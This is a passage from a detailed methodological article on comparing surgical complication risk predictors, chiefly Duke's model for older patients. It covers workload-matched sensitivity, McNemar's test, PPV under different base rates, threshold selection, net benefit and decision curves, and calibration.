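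One number in the paper makes the criteria look worse than they were. Corey and colleagues compare a complication rate of 37.99% among the patients their model flagged with 16.55% among those the criteria flagged. But 16.55% is the complication rate of the whole group of 5,734 (949 ÷ 5,734), which would mean that the criteria did no better than picking patients at random. The right number is the criteria's PPV, which the paper itself gives as 22.47%. The criteria were weak but better than chance. They caught 73% of complications, while a random list of the same length would have caught 54%.

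The gain in sensitivity understates the model's advantage here because the model flagged fewer patients than the criteria did. The model left 3,801 patients unflagged, of whom 216 had complications. It would have to flag 1,169 of these patients to match the criteria's 3,102 flags. Choosing them at random would catch about 66 more complications, bringing the model's total to about 799, or 84% of all complications, compared with 73% for the criteria. The model would do at least this well as long as it ranks patients below its threshold no worse than chance. If one in ten of the added patients had a complication, which is plausible for patients just under the threshold of roughly 14%, its sensitivity would be about 90%.

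The model's advantage is just as clear at equal sensitivity. It could have caught the same number of complications as the criteria, 697, with at most about 1,840 flags, about 40% fewer than the criteria needed.

Most of this advantage is probably real, but three features of the study favoured the model. First, the model learned from the same diagnosis codes that the researchers used to count complications, while the experts wrote their criteria to find older patients whom a geriatric clinic could help. A patient on nine medicines may benefit from a review of them even if the operation goes smoothly, so some of the 2,405 false positives would not have been wasted appointments. Second, the model's inputs included the number of procedure codes recorded for the operation, which nobody knows for certain at booking. Third, the researchers tested the criteria at only one cut-off and did not try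 a stricter one, such as requiring patients to meet two criteria.

The researchers also left out 45,849 operations, nearly a third of the total, because of missing data, most often the list of medicines. Subtracting the published totals shows that 14.4% of the excluded operations led to a complication, compared with 16.0% of those included, and that death rates were also close (0.57% and 0.51%). The exclusions don't seem to have changed the mix of patients much, but a tool in clinical use would need a way to score people without a medicine list.

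The comparison also can't show how sensitive the model would be at a much smaller workload. Duke's clinicians told the researchers that they could handle 35% of patients, close to the share of older patients that the model flagged. But the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the university group that developed the model, wrote in December 2023 that Duke's preoperative clinic sees about 50,000 patients a year and that 15–20% of them need extra preparation. If the clinic had room for only 20% of the older patients, the model's sensitivity would be between 46% and 73%, based on the published figures. A chart of sensitivity at every workload would have given the exact figure.

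### An apparent loss that disappears at equal workload

In another comparison from the same study, sensitivity alone gives the wrong impression that boosted decision trees (the method that MySurgeryRisk later used) performed worse than the simpler lasso model. On all 11,500 test operations, sensitivity was 72.5% for the boosted trees and 77.5% for the lasso model.

The two models used different thresholds, 14.4% predicted risk for the lasso and 17.4% for the trees. The workload formula gives the share of patients flagged as about 33% for the lasso and 29% for the trees. The paper lists the share of "high-risk patients" as 36% and 39%, but those numbers are the two models' PPVs, repeated in a column that appears to show workload. A reader who took them as workload would conclude that the trees caught fewer complications despite flagging more patients.

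Lowering the trees' threshold to flag another 4% of patients would close most of the gap in sensitivity. Patients whose predicted risk is just below the 17.4% threshold should have a complication rate of about 16%, if the predictions are accurate. Flagging them would catch another 4 or 5% of all complications and raise the trees' sensitivity to about 77%. The two models' AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were 0.836 and 0.835. The models performed almost equally well when they flagged the same number of patients, and Duke's clinicians preferred the lasso because they could see how much each input added to a patient's risk.

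### Testing whether the gain could be luck

Thirty-six more complications out of 949 is a small enough difference that chance might explain it. The right test is a paired one, because both methods judged the same patients. McNemar's test, the standard choice, ignores the patients with complications whom both methods caught and those whom both missed, since neither group helps to show which method is more sensitive. It uses only two numbers:

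- b, the complications that only the model caught
- c, the complications that only the criteria caught

If the methods were equally sensitive, each of these patients would be as likely to fall into b as into c, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference b − c would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test statistic is

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 36 ÷ √(b + c)

and a z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The tables fix b − c at 36, but b + c depends on how far the two methods' lists overlapped, which Corey and colleagues did not report.

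The counts do limit the possible values of b and c. If the model caught every complication that the criteria caught, then c is 0 and b is 36. If the criteria caught all 216 complications that the model missed, then c is 216 and b is 252.

| Caught only by criteria (c) | Caught only by model (b) | z | Gain in sensitivity, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 6.0 | 2.6 to 5.0 points |
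| 100 | 136 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 7.0 points |
| 150 | 186 | 2.0 | 0.0 to 7.6 points |
| 216 | 252 | 1.7 | −0.7 to 8.3 points |

Depending on c, the same published result could therefore be overwhelming evidence of a gain in sensitivity or fall short of significance. If the two methods caught complications independently of each other, the criteria would have caught about 159 that the model missed (c ≈ 159), and z would be 1.9. Both methods, however, draw on a patient's medicines and other illnesses, so they probably agreed more often than that, which would make c smaller and z larger. The gain in sensitivity is probably not due to chance, but the paper doesn't report enough to confirm this.

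The drop in false positives is clear. Applying the same test to the 4,785 patients without a complication gives a z of at least 20, however much the two methods' false positives overlap. The evidence from Duke is therefore stronger for the shorter list of flagged patients than for the gain in sensitivity.

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about sensitivity by saving both tools' flags for every patient and publishing b and c. They should match the workloads before running McNemar's test. Without that matching, and with enough patients, the test would find a significant gain in the invented case above, even though nearly all of that gain came from flagging more people.

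### A comparison that rests on twelve deaths

Corey and colleagues also compared their model for predicting death within 30 days with the NSQIP calculator. Someone had to type each patient's details into both, so they used only 75 patients. They deliberately included extra patients who had died, bringing deaths to 16% of the sample. The model had a sensitivity of 92% and the calculator 75%, an apparent gain of 17 points.

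Of the 75 patients, 12 (16%) died. The model had flagged 11 of them and the calculator 9, so the 17-point difference in sensitivity comes from two patients. The published rates imply that each tool flagged 37 of the 75, so the model didn't gain sensitivity by flagging more patients. But the numbers are far too small to rule out chance.

With so few cases, the exact version of McNemar's test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the formula for z. Because the model missed only one death, either it caught two deaths that the calculator missed and the calculator caught none that the model missed (p = 0.5), or those counts were three and one (p = 0.625). If the tools were equally good, a difference of two deaths or more would turn up at least half the time.

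The model could not have shown a significant gain in sensitivity even if it had caught every death. The calculator missed only three, so the p-value would have been 0.25, the same as for three heads in three coin tosses. Significance takes at least six deaths that one tool caught and the other missed, and the same tool must have caught all six, so validation studies need many more events than this one had.

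The AUROCs of 0.79 for the model and 0.67 for the calculator are also imprecise because so few patients died. By a standard approximation, an AUROC based on 12 deaths and 63 survivors has a margin of error of about 0.16 to 0.18, larger than the 0.12 gap between the two. Corey and colleagues list the small sample among the study's limitations but still describe the comparison as showing "the superior performance" of their model on Duke's patients.

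### How the frequency of the outcome changes PPV

Including extra patients who died was a reasonable way to get a steadier estimate of sensitivity from a sample of 75. Sensitivity depends only on the patients who died and specificity only on the survivors, so the extra deaths distort neither if the researchers picked at random within each group. PPV depends on both groups, so it rises with the share of deaths in the sample. The paper reports PPVs of 30% for the model and 24% for the calculator, but both would be lower in a real clinic, where a smaller share of patients die.

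Correcting the PPV for the sample's high death rate is easiest with odds. The model flagged 92% of the patients who died and 41% of those who survived, so a flag multiplies the odds of death by 0.92 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.2. In the sample, the odds of death were 12 to 63 before any flag. Among flagged patients they were 11 to 26, which is a PPV of 30%. Among all of Duke's surgical patients, about 1 in 200 died, so the odds before a flag were 1 to 199. Multiplying by 2.2 gives about 1 to 90, a PPV of roughly 1%.

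Older patients die more often, but the positive predictive value (PPV) is still low for them. Premo, Shi and colleagues (2022) described a later Duke model in *A Geriatric-Specific Morbidity and Mortality Risk Stratification Tool* and reported that 1.0% of patients aged 65 or over died within 30 days.

| Share of patients who die | PPV of the Duke model | PPV of the NSQIP calculator |
|---|---|---|
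| 16% (the test sample) | 30% | 24% |
| 1.0% (Duke patients aged 65 or over) | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% (all Duke surgical patients) | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Among 10,000 ordinary patients, 50 of whom die, the model would flag about 4,150, of whom 46, or about 1%, would die. A surgeon who had read that 30% of flagged patients die might overstate a patient's risk or advise against an operation.

The same correction applies when a hospital uses a PPV from a study of sicker patients. The Duke model for any complication had a PPV of 38% among patients over 65, 16.55% of whom had a complication. After knee replacement, about 4% of patients have a complication by the NSQIP definition. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its PPV would be about 11%. The true PPV could be lower, because models tend to rank patients less well when they are all having the same type of operation.

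The number of patients a gain in sensitivity affects also depends on how common the outcome is. A gain of 3.8 points means about six more complications caught per 1,000 patients when 16.55% of patients have one, but fewer than two when 4% do. Even if the 17-point gain for death were real, it would mean one more death flagged in advance for every 1,200 operations. Reporting the gain per 1,000 patients, next to the change in the number of flags, lets a clinic manager weigh the additional complications caught against any extra flags.

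### When mild and severe complications count the same

The figure of 949 complications in the Duke comparison counts patients who had at least one. Corey and colleagues sorted 271 diagnosis codes into groups such as cardiac, kidney and skin complications, and counted a patient as having "any complication" if a code from any group appeared. A patient with a brief disturbance of heart rhythm therefore counts as much as one who goes into shock, a life-threatening failure of the circulation.

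Common complications make up most of the pooled outcome. In the full data, cardiac complications followed 6.1% of operations, shock 0.7% and death 0.5%. Of every 100 patients with a complication, about 38 had a cardiac one and 4 had shock. A model trained to predict the pooled outcome will mostly learn to find the common events, and its sensitivity will mostly reflect how well it finds them.

A gain on the total can therefore hide a loss on the complications that matter most. If shock made up the same share of the total among the older patients as in the full data, about 40 of the 949 had it. The paper doesn't break down this comparison by type of complication, so the split below is invented, but it adds up to the published totals.

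| | Caught by criteria | Caught by model | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock (40 patients) | 34 | 26 | −20 points |
| All other complications (909 patients) | 663 | 707 | +4.8 points |
| Any complication (949 patients) | 697 | 733 | +3.8 points |

On these figures, switching to the model would find 44 more patients with other complications but eight fewer with shock. Many surgeons would refuse that trade, yet the study reported the result in the bottom row.

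There is no sign that this happened at Duke. The researchers built a separate model for each type of complication, and the one for shock had the highest AUROC, at 0.924. But they flagged patients using the model for any complication and don't report how well that model ranked patients who went on to have shock. A hospital that cares most about severe events could flag patients using a model trained on those events.

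Performance can also vary widely between serious complications. In the later version by Premo and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.96 for shock but 0.76 for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They plan to define complications more narrowly, for example by separating heart attacks from other cardiac events, so that staff can act on the predictions. Corey and colleagues also acknowledge that their groups are too broad for a clinician to know which complication to expect.

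A hospital running its own comparison can limit the main outcome to complications of grade III and above, and report sensitivity separately for the most severe ones. There will usually be too few of these for a statistical test to be conclusive, but the counts would still show a loss of sensitivity like the one in the table, which the hospital could then investigate in a larger set of records.

### What became of the Duke tool

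According to a blog post by its first author (Corey, in *Pythia*), the model began as a predictor for high-risk older patients, and the team then extended it to all of Duke's surgical patients and put it into an online calculator. An early project page from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a pilot in which staff sorted patients by risk when they were referred for surgery. The page lists AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.90 for the full model and 0.68 to 0.87 for the older-patient version.

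In *Duke-Developed AI Tool Amplifies Surgical Expertise in Predicting Spine Outcomes*, an undated Duke Health interview, the neurosurgeon Oren Gottfried describes using Pythia to help choose which spine patients should see a geriatrician or anaesthetist before surgery, and which might do better without an operation. He reports "a very nice trend" in readmissions and length of stay but gives no figures. Without a comparison group, such a trend could have other causes, including changes that hospitals make to shorten stays.

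The developers then found that the model's predictions came too late for surgeons, who needed them before scheduling an operation, while there was still time to prepare the patient or choose another treatment. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation writes that the original model "required substantial adaption". The team trained separate models for the time of scheduling and for the day before surgery. The model for death within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.78 in patients aged 65 or over when it used only data from before a surgical case was created. Premo and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.92 for an version of the model in the same age group. The two versions may differ in other ways, but one would expect a drop of that size when a model loses information that arrives late.

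The rebuilt tool, called Pythion, needs only a patient's record number and the planned procedure. By early 2025 surgeons and anaesthetists were testing it without acting on its predictions, and the team aimed to review more than 100 cases, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025). The project overview in the institute's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) mentions neither Pythia nor Pythion. The work may have stopped, or the team may have had nothing new to announce that year.

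## Choosing the threshold at which patients are flagged

Duke's model flagged every patient with a predicted risk of at least 14.4%. Corey and colleagues chose that threshold because it maximised a statistic, without considering what a referral costs or achieves. A hospital that knows what it will do when a patient is flagged can choose its threshold based on the consequences.

### From consequences to a threshold

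Suppose that failing to refer a patient who goes on to have a complication is as bad as making k needless referrals. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected cost of not referring is p × k. The expected cost of referring is 1 − p, the chance that the referral turns out to be needless. The two costs are equal when

p × k = 1 − p, so p = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

The hospital should refer patients whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold, which depends on how many needless referrals would be as bad as one missed case. If the number is 19, the threshold is 5%. If it is 9, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 4, the threshold is 20%.

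The loss from a missed case is the benefit the referral would have brought, not the whole harm of the complication. If the clinic could not have prevented the complication, the patient lost nothing by not being referred. The threshold therefore depends on how well the clinic prevents complications. Corey and colleagues cite an average cost of over $11,000 for a major complication in the United States. Suppose a clinic visit costs $220 (an invented figure) and only financial costs matter.

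| Share of complications the visit prevents | Average saving for a patient who would have had one | Needless visits as bad as one missed case (k) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 5 | $4,400 | 19 | 5% |
| 1 in 5 | $2,200 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | $1,100 | 4 | 20% |

The threshold is the cost of the visit divided by the saving, so if the clinic were half as effective, the threshold would double. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a similar example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth giving to patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

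Monetary costs leave out pain, disability and death. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) instead count how many patients in 100 die or become seriously ill. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They put the figure at 95 for women with a missed cancer, 15 for women whose cancer is found and treated, and 5 for women who have surgery for a benign tumour. Finding and treating a cancer spares 80 women in 100 from death or serious illness, and needless surgery harms 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

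Few hospitals have figures this complete, but they can ask clinicians how many needless referrals they would accept to find one patient who needs the clinic. The answers will differ. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. A hospital should agree on a plausible range before the comparison and check whether the same tool performs better across the whole range.

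### When the flag triggers something expensive

The threshold should be higher for an intensive care bed than for a clinic visit, unless the bed prevents proportionately more harm. Suppose a night in intensive care costs $1,650 more than a night on the ward and halves the average cost of a complication, saving $5,500. The threshold is then 1,650 ÷ 5,500, or 30%.

Booking a bed for one patient may also cause another patient's operation to be cancelled. *Is the Critical Care Resuscitation Unit Sustainable* describes a hospital where urgent heart and brain surgery patients used to go straight to the specialist intensive care units, causing cancellations of planned operations that needed those beds. If one booking in five causes a cancellation that costs $5,500, the average cost of a booking rises by $1,100, to $2,750, and the threshold rises to 50%. Wynants and colleagues similarly argue that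 a needless referral does more harm where the waiting list is long, because it delays someone who needs the appointment.

A hospital that uses one predictor both to send patients to the clinic and to book intensive care beds therefore needs two thresholds. With these invented costs, a patient with a 15% risk should go to the clinic if the clinic prevents a fifth of complications, but should not have an intensive care bed booked.

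### Maximising sensitivity plus specificity

Many researchers choose the threshold from the data, usually by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. This weighting isn't neutral, because the two points represent different numbers of patients.

Among the 5,734 older patients at Duke, 949 had a complication and 4,785 did not. One percentage point of sensitivity therefore represents about 9.5 patients with a complication, and one point of specificity represents about 48 without. The Youden index weights these points equally, so it treats one missed complication as equivalent to 4,785 ÷ 949, or about five, needless referrals. By the formula above, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5.04), or 16.6%, which is the complication rate in this group. In any group of patients,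 if the predicted risks are accurate, the Youden index is highest when the threshold equals the complication rate.

The thresholds in published studies fit this pattern. Corey and colleagues used the method for three kinds of model and got thresholds of 14.4%, 14.9% and 17.4%, in data where 16.0% of operations led to a complication. The MySurgeryRisk thresholds, chosen the same way, were 9% for intensive care admission and 1% for death, close to the base rates of 9.9% and 0.8%.

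About 4% of knee replacements and 18% of bowel resections lead to a complication. Using a separate Youden threshold for each operation would therefore mean counting one missed complication as equal to 24 needless referrals after a knee replacement but fewer than five after a bowel resection. These weights would differ even if the clinic visit and the complication were identical, because they come from the base rates, which have nothing to do with how burdensome a referral is or what it prevents.

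Researchers still use the method. *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification*, a 2026 study of hip-fracture surgery, gives 34% as the best threshold for predicting death within a year, with a sensitivity of 51.7% and a specificity of 75.0%. That threshold is right only if missing a patient who will die is about twice as bad as giving extra care to one who will survive. If the extra care is a visit from a geriatrician, most clinicians would probably accept far more than two needless visits to avoid missing one such patient. The study also reports results at a threshold of 30%, where sensitivity rises to 58.4% and specificity falls to 65.5%.

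Statistically chosen cut-offs also vary between studies. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* examined the cut-offs that studies had proposed for three measures of heart function. These differed almost entirely because the studies' patients had different average values, so a hospital that adopts such a cut-off from elsewhere is using one that reflects another hospital's mix of patients.

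### Why a threshold tuned on the test data flatters the model

A second problem arises when researchers choose the threshold on the same patients they use to report the results. In a test set with 100 complications, a sensitivity of about 77% has a standard error of roughly four points. If researchers try 20 thresholds and keep the one with the best total, they will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance, so performance will usually drop in the next group of patients. The existing rule's results aren't inflated in this way if staff fixed its cut-off years earlier.

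Corey and colleagues do not state clearly whether they set the threshold on their test set. If they did, the benefit to the model was probably small. The published rates imply about 1,800 complications in that set, which gives sensitivity a standard error of about one percentage point, and the model's specificity was 25 points higher than that of the expert criteria. The benefit could be larger at a single hospital with a year of data, which would have fewer complications. Such a hospital should choose the threshold on earlier patients, record it, and keep it fixed during the test.

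### Requiring a minimum sensitivity

Some hospitals prefer to start from a requirement such as "the tool must catch 90% of complications". A tool can meet that requirement by flagging 90% of patients at random, so the requirement should be paired with at least a limit on workload.

Even with a good model, requiring a minimum sensitivity sets the threshold without regard to consequences. Van Calster and colleagues write that this requirement has "no decision-analytic basis", because the threshold it produces depends on the base rate and on how well the model separates patients. Wynants and colleagues give ADNEX's sensitivity as 93% at a threshold of 20% and 88% at 31%, so a 90% minimum would put the threshold between the two. That would value a missed cancer at between two and four needless interventions. Duke's model caught only 77% of complications at a threshold of 14.4%, so a 90% minimum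 would require a threshold well below that and value a missed complication at more than six needless referrals. Clinicians might defend either value, but neither would come from weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a needless intervention or referral.

A minimum sensitivity can still be useful as a warning. If the tool catches only 40% of severe complications at the threshold chosen by weighing the consequences of missed complications and false alarms, the hospital should know that before relying on the tool to find them.

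### Working within a fixed number of places

Capacity often limits how many patients a hospital can usefully flag. Duke's clinicians had room for 35% of patients, about as many as the Youden threshold happened to flag. If there had been room for only 20%, the Youden index would still have given a threshold of 14.4%, and staff would have had to turn away about four in ten of the flagged patients.

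An alternative is to rank patients by predicted risk and flag the top N, where N is the number the clinic can see. If the ranking is good, no other group of N patients is expected to include more complications. This method keeps the clinic full, and staff don't need to agree on how much weight to give a missed case.

Filling every place in the clinic can waste money, though. Suppose weighing the consequences gives a threshold of 10%. If the last patient to get a place has a risk of 18%, patients with risks between 10% and 18% would benefit from a visit but cannot have one, and the more of them there are, the stronger the case for adding appointments. If the last patient has a risk of 4%, some of the visits cost more than they save. The sensible policy is to take patients in order of risk until the places run out or the risk falls below the threshold.

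Flagging patients by rank is harder when the numbers of patients and appointments vary from day to day. A patient with a 12% risk might get an appointment on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Wednesday. Staff also have to decide about Monday's patients before they know who will book later in the week. With a fixed threshold, patients with the same risk are treated alike, but the number of patients flagged varies.

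The size of that problem depends on how long the hospital can wait. Suppose a clinic has 10 places a day and the threshold flags an average of 10 patients a day, with random variation (a Poisson distribution). On average, about 1.25 flagged patients a day, or one in eight, won't get a place, and the same number of places will go unused on quieter days. If staff can spread the same patients over a week's 50 places, only about one in 18 will miss out. A preoperative clinic can usually do this because its patients are weeks from surgery, but an intensive care unit deciding about tonight's beds can't.

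*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) shows how to estimate how much of a tool's value remains under such limits before anyone uses it. In one example, only three intensive care beds are available, which reduces the value of a model that recommends admission. Letting staff convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, but the calculation penalises needless admissions to those beds more heavily. It can show that a hospital's bottleneck is beds, in which case a better predictor would not help much.

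### Net benefit

Once a hospital has a threshold, it can use the same reasoning to score each tool. Net benefit gives one point for every complication the tool flags and takes away a fraction of a point for every needless flag. At threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who have a complication), FP is the number of false positives (flagged patients who don't), and n is the number of patients assessed. The fraction t/(1 − t) equals 1/k, the harm of one needless referral as a fraction of the harm of one missed case. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so nine needless referrals offset the benefit of catching one complication.

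For the Duke model at its own threshold of 14.4%, the fraction is 0.144 ÷ 0.856, or 0.168. The model flagged 733 patients who had a complication and 1,200 who didn't, so its net benefit is 733/5,734 − (1,200/5,734) × 0.168 = 0.093. The table gives the same calculation for the expert criteria and for referring all 5,734 patients, at four thresholds. Referring nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Each tool's flags are the same as in the published comparison at every threshold, and only the penalty for a needless referral changes.

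| Threshold | Duke model | Expert criteria | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.117 | 0.099 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| 14.4% | 0.093 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.017 | −0.043 |

The model's score of 0.093 is equivalent to catching 93 complications per 1,000 patients with no needless referrals. The criteria's score is equivalent to catching 51. About 35 of the 42 per 1,000 difference comes from the model flagging fewer patients, and only about 6 from the additional complications it caught.

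Dividing a difference in net benefit by t/(1 − t) converts it into needless referrals avoided, which may mean more to a clinic manager. At a threshold (t) of 14.4%, the benefit of replacing the criteria with the model is equivalent to 25 fewer needless referrals per 100 patients, with no change in the number of complications caught.

At a 5% threshold, referring everyone beats both tools. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* that a tool beats referring everyone only if the complication rate among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold. The Duke model left out 3,801 patients, of whom 216 (5.7%) had a complication, so a hospital that considers a 5% risk worth a referral should have wanted to refer them. The 2,632 patients left out by the criteria had a complication rate of 9.6%, which is why the criteria barely beat referring everyone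 at a 10% threshold.

### Reading a decision curve

The 5% row understates the model's performance, because a hospital that set its threshold at 5% would flag everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more, not just those above 14.4%. The patients left out would then be at lower risk, and if the predicted risks were accurate, the model would do at least as well as referring everyone. The 20% row also understates its performance slightly, because the hospital would no longer flag patients with risks between 14.4% and 20%. Correcting these rows requires the individual predictions, which Corey and colleagues did not publish.

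A decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold, makes this correction. Researchers flag the patients again at each threshold before calculating the model's net benefit. A yes-or-no rule such as Duke's criteria has only one set of flags, so its line starts at the share of patients who are true positives and falls as the threshold rises, because each needless referral then counts more heavily. The line for referring everyone starts at the base rate and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. The line for referring nobody is flat at zero.

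A hospital reads the chart by finding the highest line within its own range of thresholds. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues compare a model with a yes-or-no test in an invented study of men who might need a prostate biopsy. The model's line is the highest except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying everyone is better. Few doctors would want a threshold that low for an invasive procedure, so the model is the best choice for nearly all of them.

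The hospital has to choose its range of thresholds first, based on the consequences of flagging or not flagging a patient, and then use the chart to see which tool does best within that range. Readers sometimes make the mistake of working in the opposite order, for example by setting the threshold between 30% and 40% because a model does best there.

Beating a policy of treating everyone can also be too easy. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* concerns an inflammatory reaction after aortic aneurysm repair. At a threshold of 20%, the model's net benefit in later patients was 5.9 per 100, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone. The −4.0 implies that about 17% of patients had the reaction. Treating everyone always has a negative net benefit when the threshold is above the base rate, so the model only had to beat treating no one, which has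 a net benefit of zero. A hospital that already uses a clinical rule needs to see the model's net benefit compared with that rule's.

Such charts are still uncommon in some parts of surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, found that few studies included one. One large national comparison did include one, and the machine-learned model had a modest advantage over the established score.

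### The 2025 guidance on performance measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, final version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both requirements and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with PPV and is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

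The guidance recommends that every study report four things:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a chart of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome

Reporting sensitivity, specificity and PPV is optional. These and other measures based on a two-by-two table are improper at most thresholds that a clinician would choose. Van Calster and colleagues show how such measures can mislead, using data on 894 women assessed with ADNEX. The model had underestimated the women's risk of cancer. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the improper summary measures of classification became markedly worse. A team that judged the model by accuracy or F1 would have rejected the correction.

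When capacity is fixed, this advice agrees with using sensitivity at equal workload as the main measure. If two tools flag the same number of patients, each additional complication that one of them catches replaces a needless referral, so the tool with the higher sensitivity has the higher net benefit at every threshold. The two approaches can conflict when the workloads differ.

### Objections to net benefit

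Vickers and colleagues argue in their 2019 guide that a hospital needs a threshold however researchers evaluate the model, because the model can't guide a decision if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high enough to act on. They are replying to critics who object that the score depends on a guess, since nobody knows the right threshold. A plausible range of thresholds is often enough. On the Duke flags, the model beats the criteria at every threshold in the table, so a hospital choosing between those two lists would not need to settle on a single threshold. It would need to settle on one if it could also refer everyone.

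Statisticians disagree more sharply about whether decision curves, which are usually published without confidence intervals, should include them. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue against requiring statistical significance. They compare choosing between models to choosing between two buses to the station. If a traveller's records show that one bus is on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, the traveller should take the first, even if the difference could be due to chance, because waiting for more data means missing the train.

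They also show how many patients a significance test could require. In an invented study of 600 men, a well-calibrated prostate model spares 9 men in 100 a biopsy at a threshold of 10%. But the confidence interval around the model's net benefit curve includes the result of biopsying every man until the study has about 20,000 patients. They prefer to estimate the probability that the model is the best option, or the value of collecting more data. Hoessly, however, advises researchers to show the uncertainty, because the observed net benefit varies from sample to sample.

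The bus comparison fits a hospital imperfectly. The traveller has to board one bus or the other and can switch for free, whereas a hospital already has a rule and must pay to install and maintain a replacement. Keeping the old rule is also a decision, and it harms patients if the old rule is worse. But when the difference is small and switching is expensive, a hospital can reasonably want more evidence first. Vickers and colleagues account for part of this expense in the 2019 guide by subtracting the burden of using a model from its net benefit.

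At Duke, the model's lead of 0.042 at 14.4% has a 95% margin of error of at most about 0.008, however much the two lists overlapped. Sampling error therefore can't explain the lead, though the features of the study that favoured the model might account for part of it.

The net benefit calculation also applies the threshold to the predicted risks without correcting them. If a model predicts an 8% risk for patients whose actual risk is 20%, they will not be flagged at a 10% threshold, so calibration matters more near the threshold than elsewhere.

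A further objection is that one tool may guide several actions. The same score might send a patient to the clinic, bring in a geriatrician and reserve a bed, each with its own threshold. Adding up the three net benefits would be wrong, because a unit of net benefit is worth something different for each action. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lifestyle programme that prevents half as many heart attacks and strokes as a statin, so its net benefit should count for half as much. The paper's "continuous net benefit" extends this to a range of actions, with a weight for each threshold.

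Researchers disagree about simpler ways of combining thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging over only the thresholds that matter, such as 5% to 20%. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues warn that an average of net benefit assumes a true positive is worth the same to every patient, when some patients gain much more from treatment than others. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, likewise find that net benefit can't be compared or added across thresholds without further assumptions.

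A hospital with only two or three possible actions can compare the tools separately at each action's threshold. It needs to weight the actions only if one tool is better for some and the other is better for the rest, and it can install only one.

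## Checking calibration and performance in the hospital that will use the tool

A threshold of 14.4% works as intended only if about 14 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 14.4% have a complication. A predictor may meet this condition where its developers built it but not elsewhere, because hospitals differ in their patients, their care and how they record complications. A hospital therefore needs to compare the predicted risks with what happened to its own patients.

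AUROC can't reveal this kind of error. Suppose a predictor sets every patient's risk 0.5 too high on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds). A patient with a true risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Adding 0.5 gives −1.70, a displayed risk of 15.5%, which is above the 14.4% threshold. Everyone moves up by the same amount, so the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same. But the hospital is now referring everyone with a true risk above 9.3%, which means accepting nearly ten needless referrals to avoid one missed case instead of the intended six or so.

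*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that tested two British heart disease risk scores on two million patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. Despite its slightly higher AUROC, the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

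### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E). The expected number of complications is the sum of all the predicted risks. If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 160 but only 120 of them have a complication, the ratio is 0.75, and the predictor overestimates risk on average.

An average can hide errors that cancel out, so the next step is to fit a logistic regression with the predictor's own output as the only input:

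log-odds of a complication = a + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Overfitting typically causes this. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average. Researchers usually estimate the calibration intercept, a, with b fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the predictor overestimates risk. The predictor in the example above has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 1.

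The table compares that predictor with another invented one. The second predictor has a calibration slope of 0.7, but its average predicted risk matches the 16% complication rate in its group of patients.

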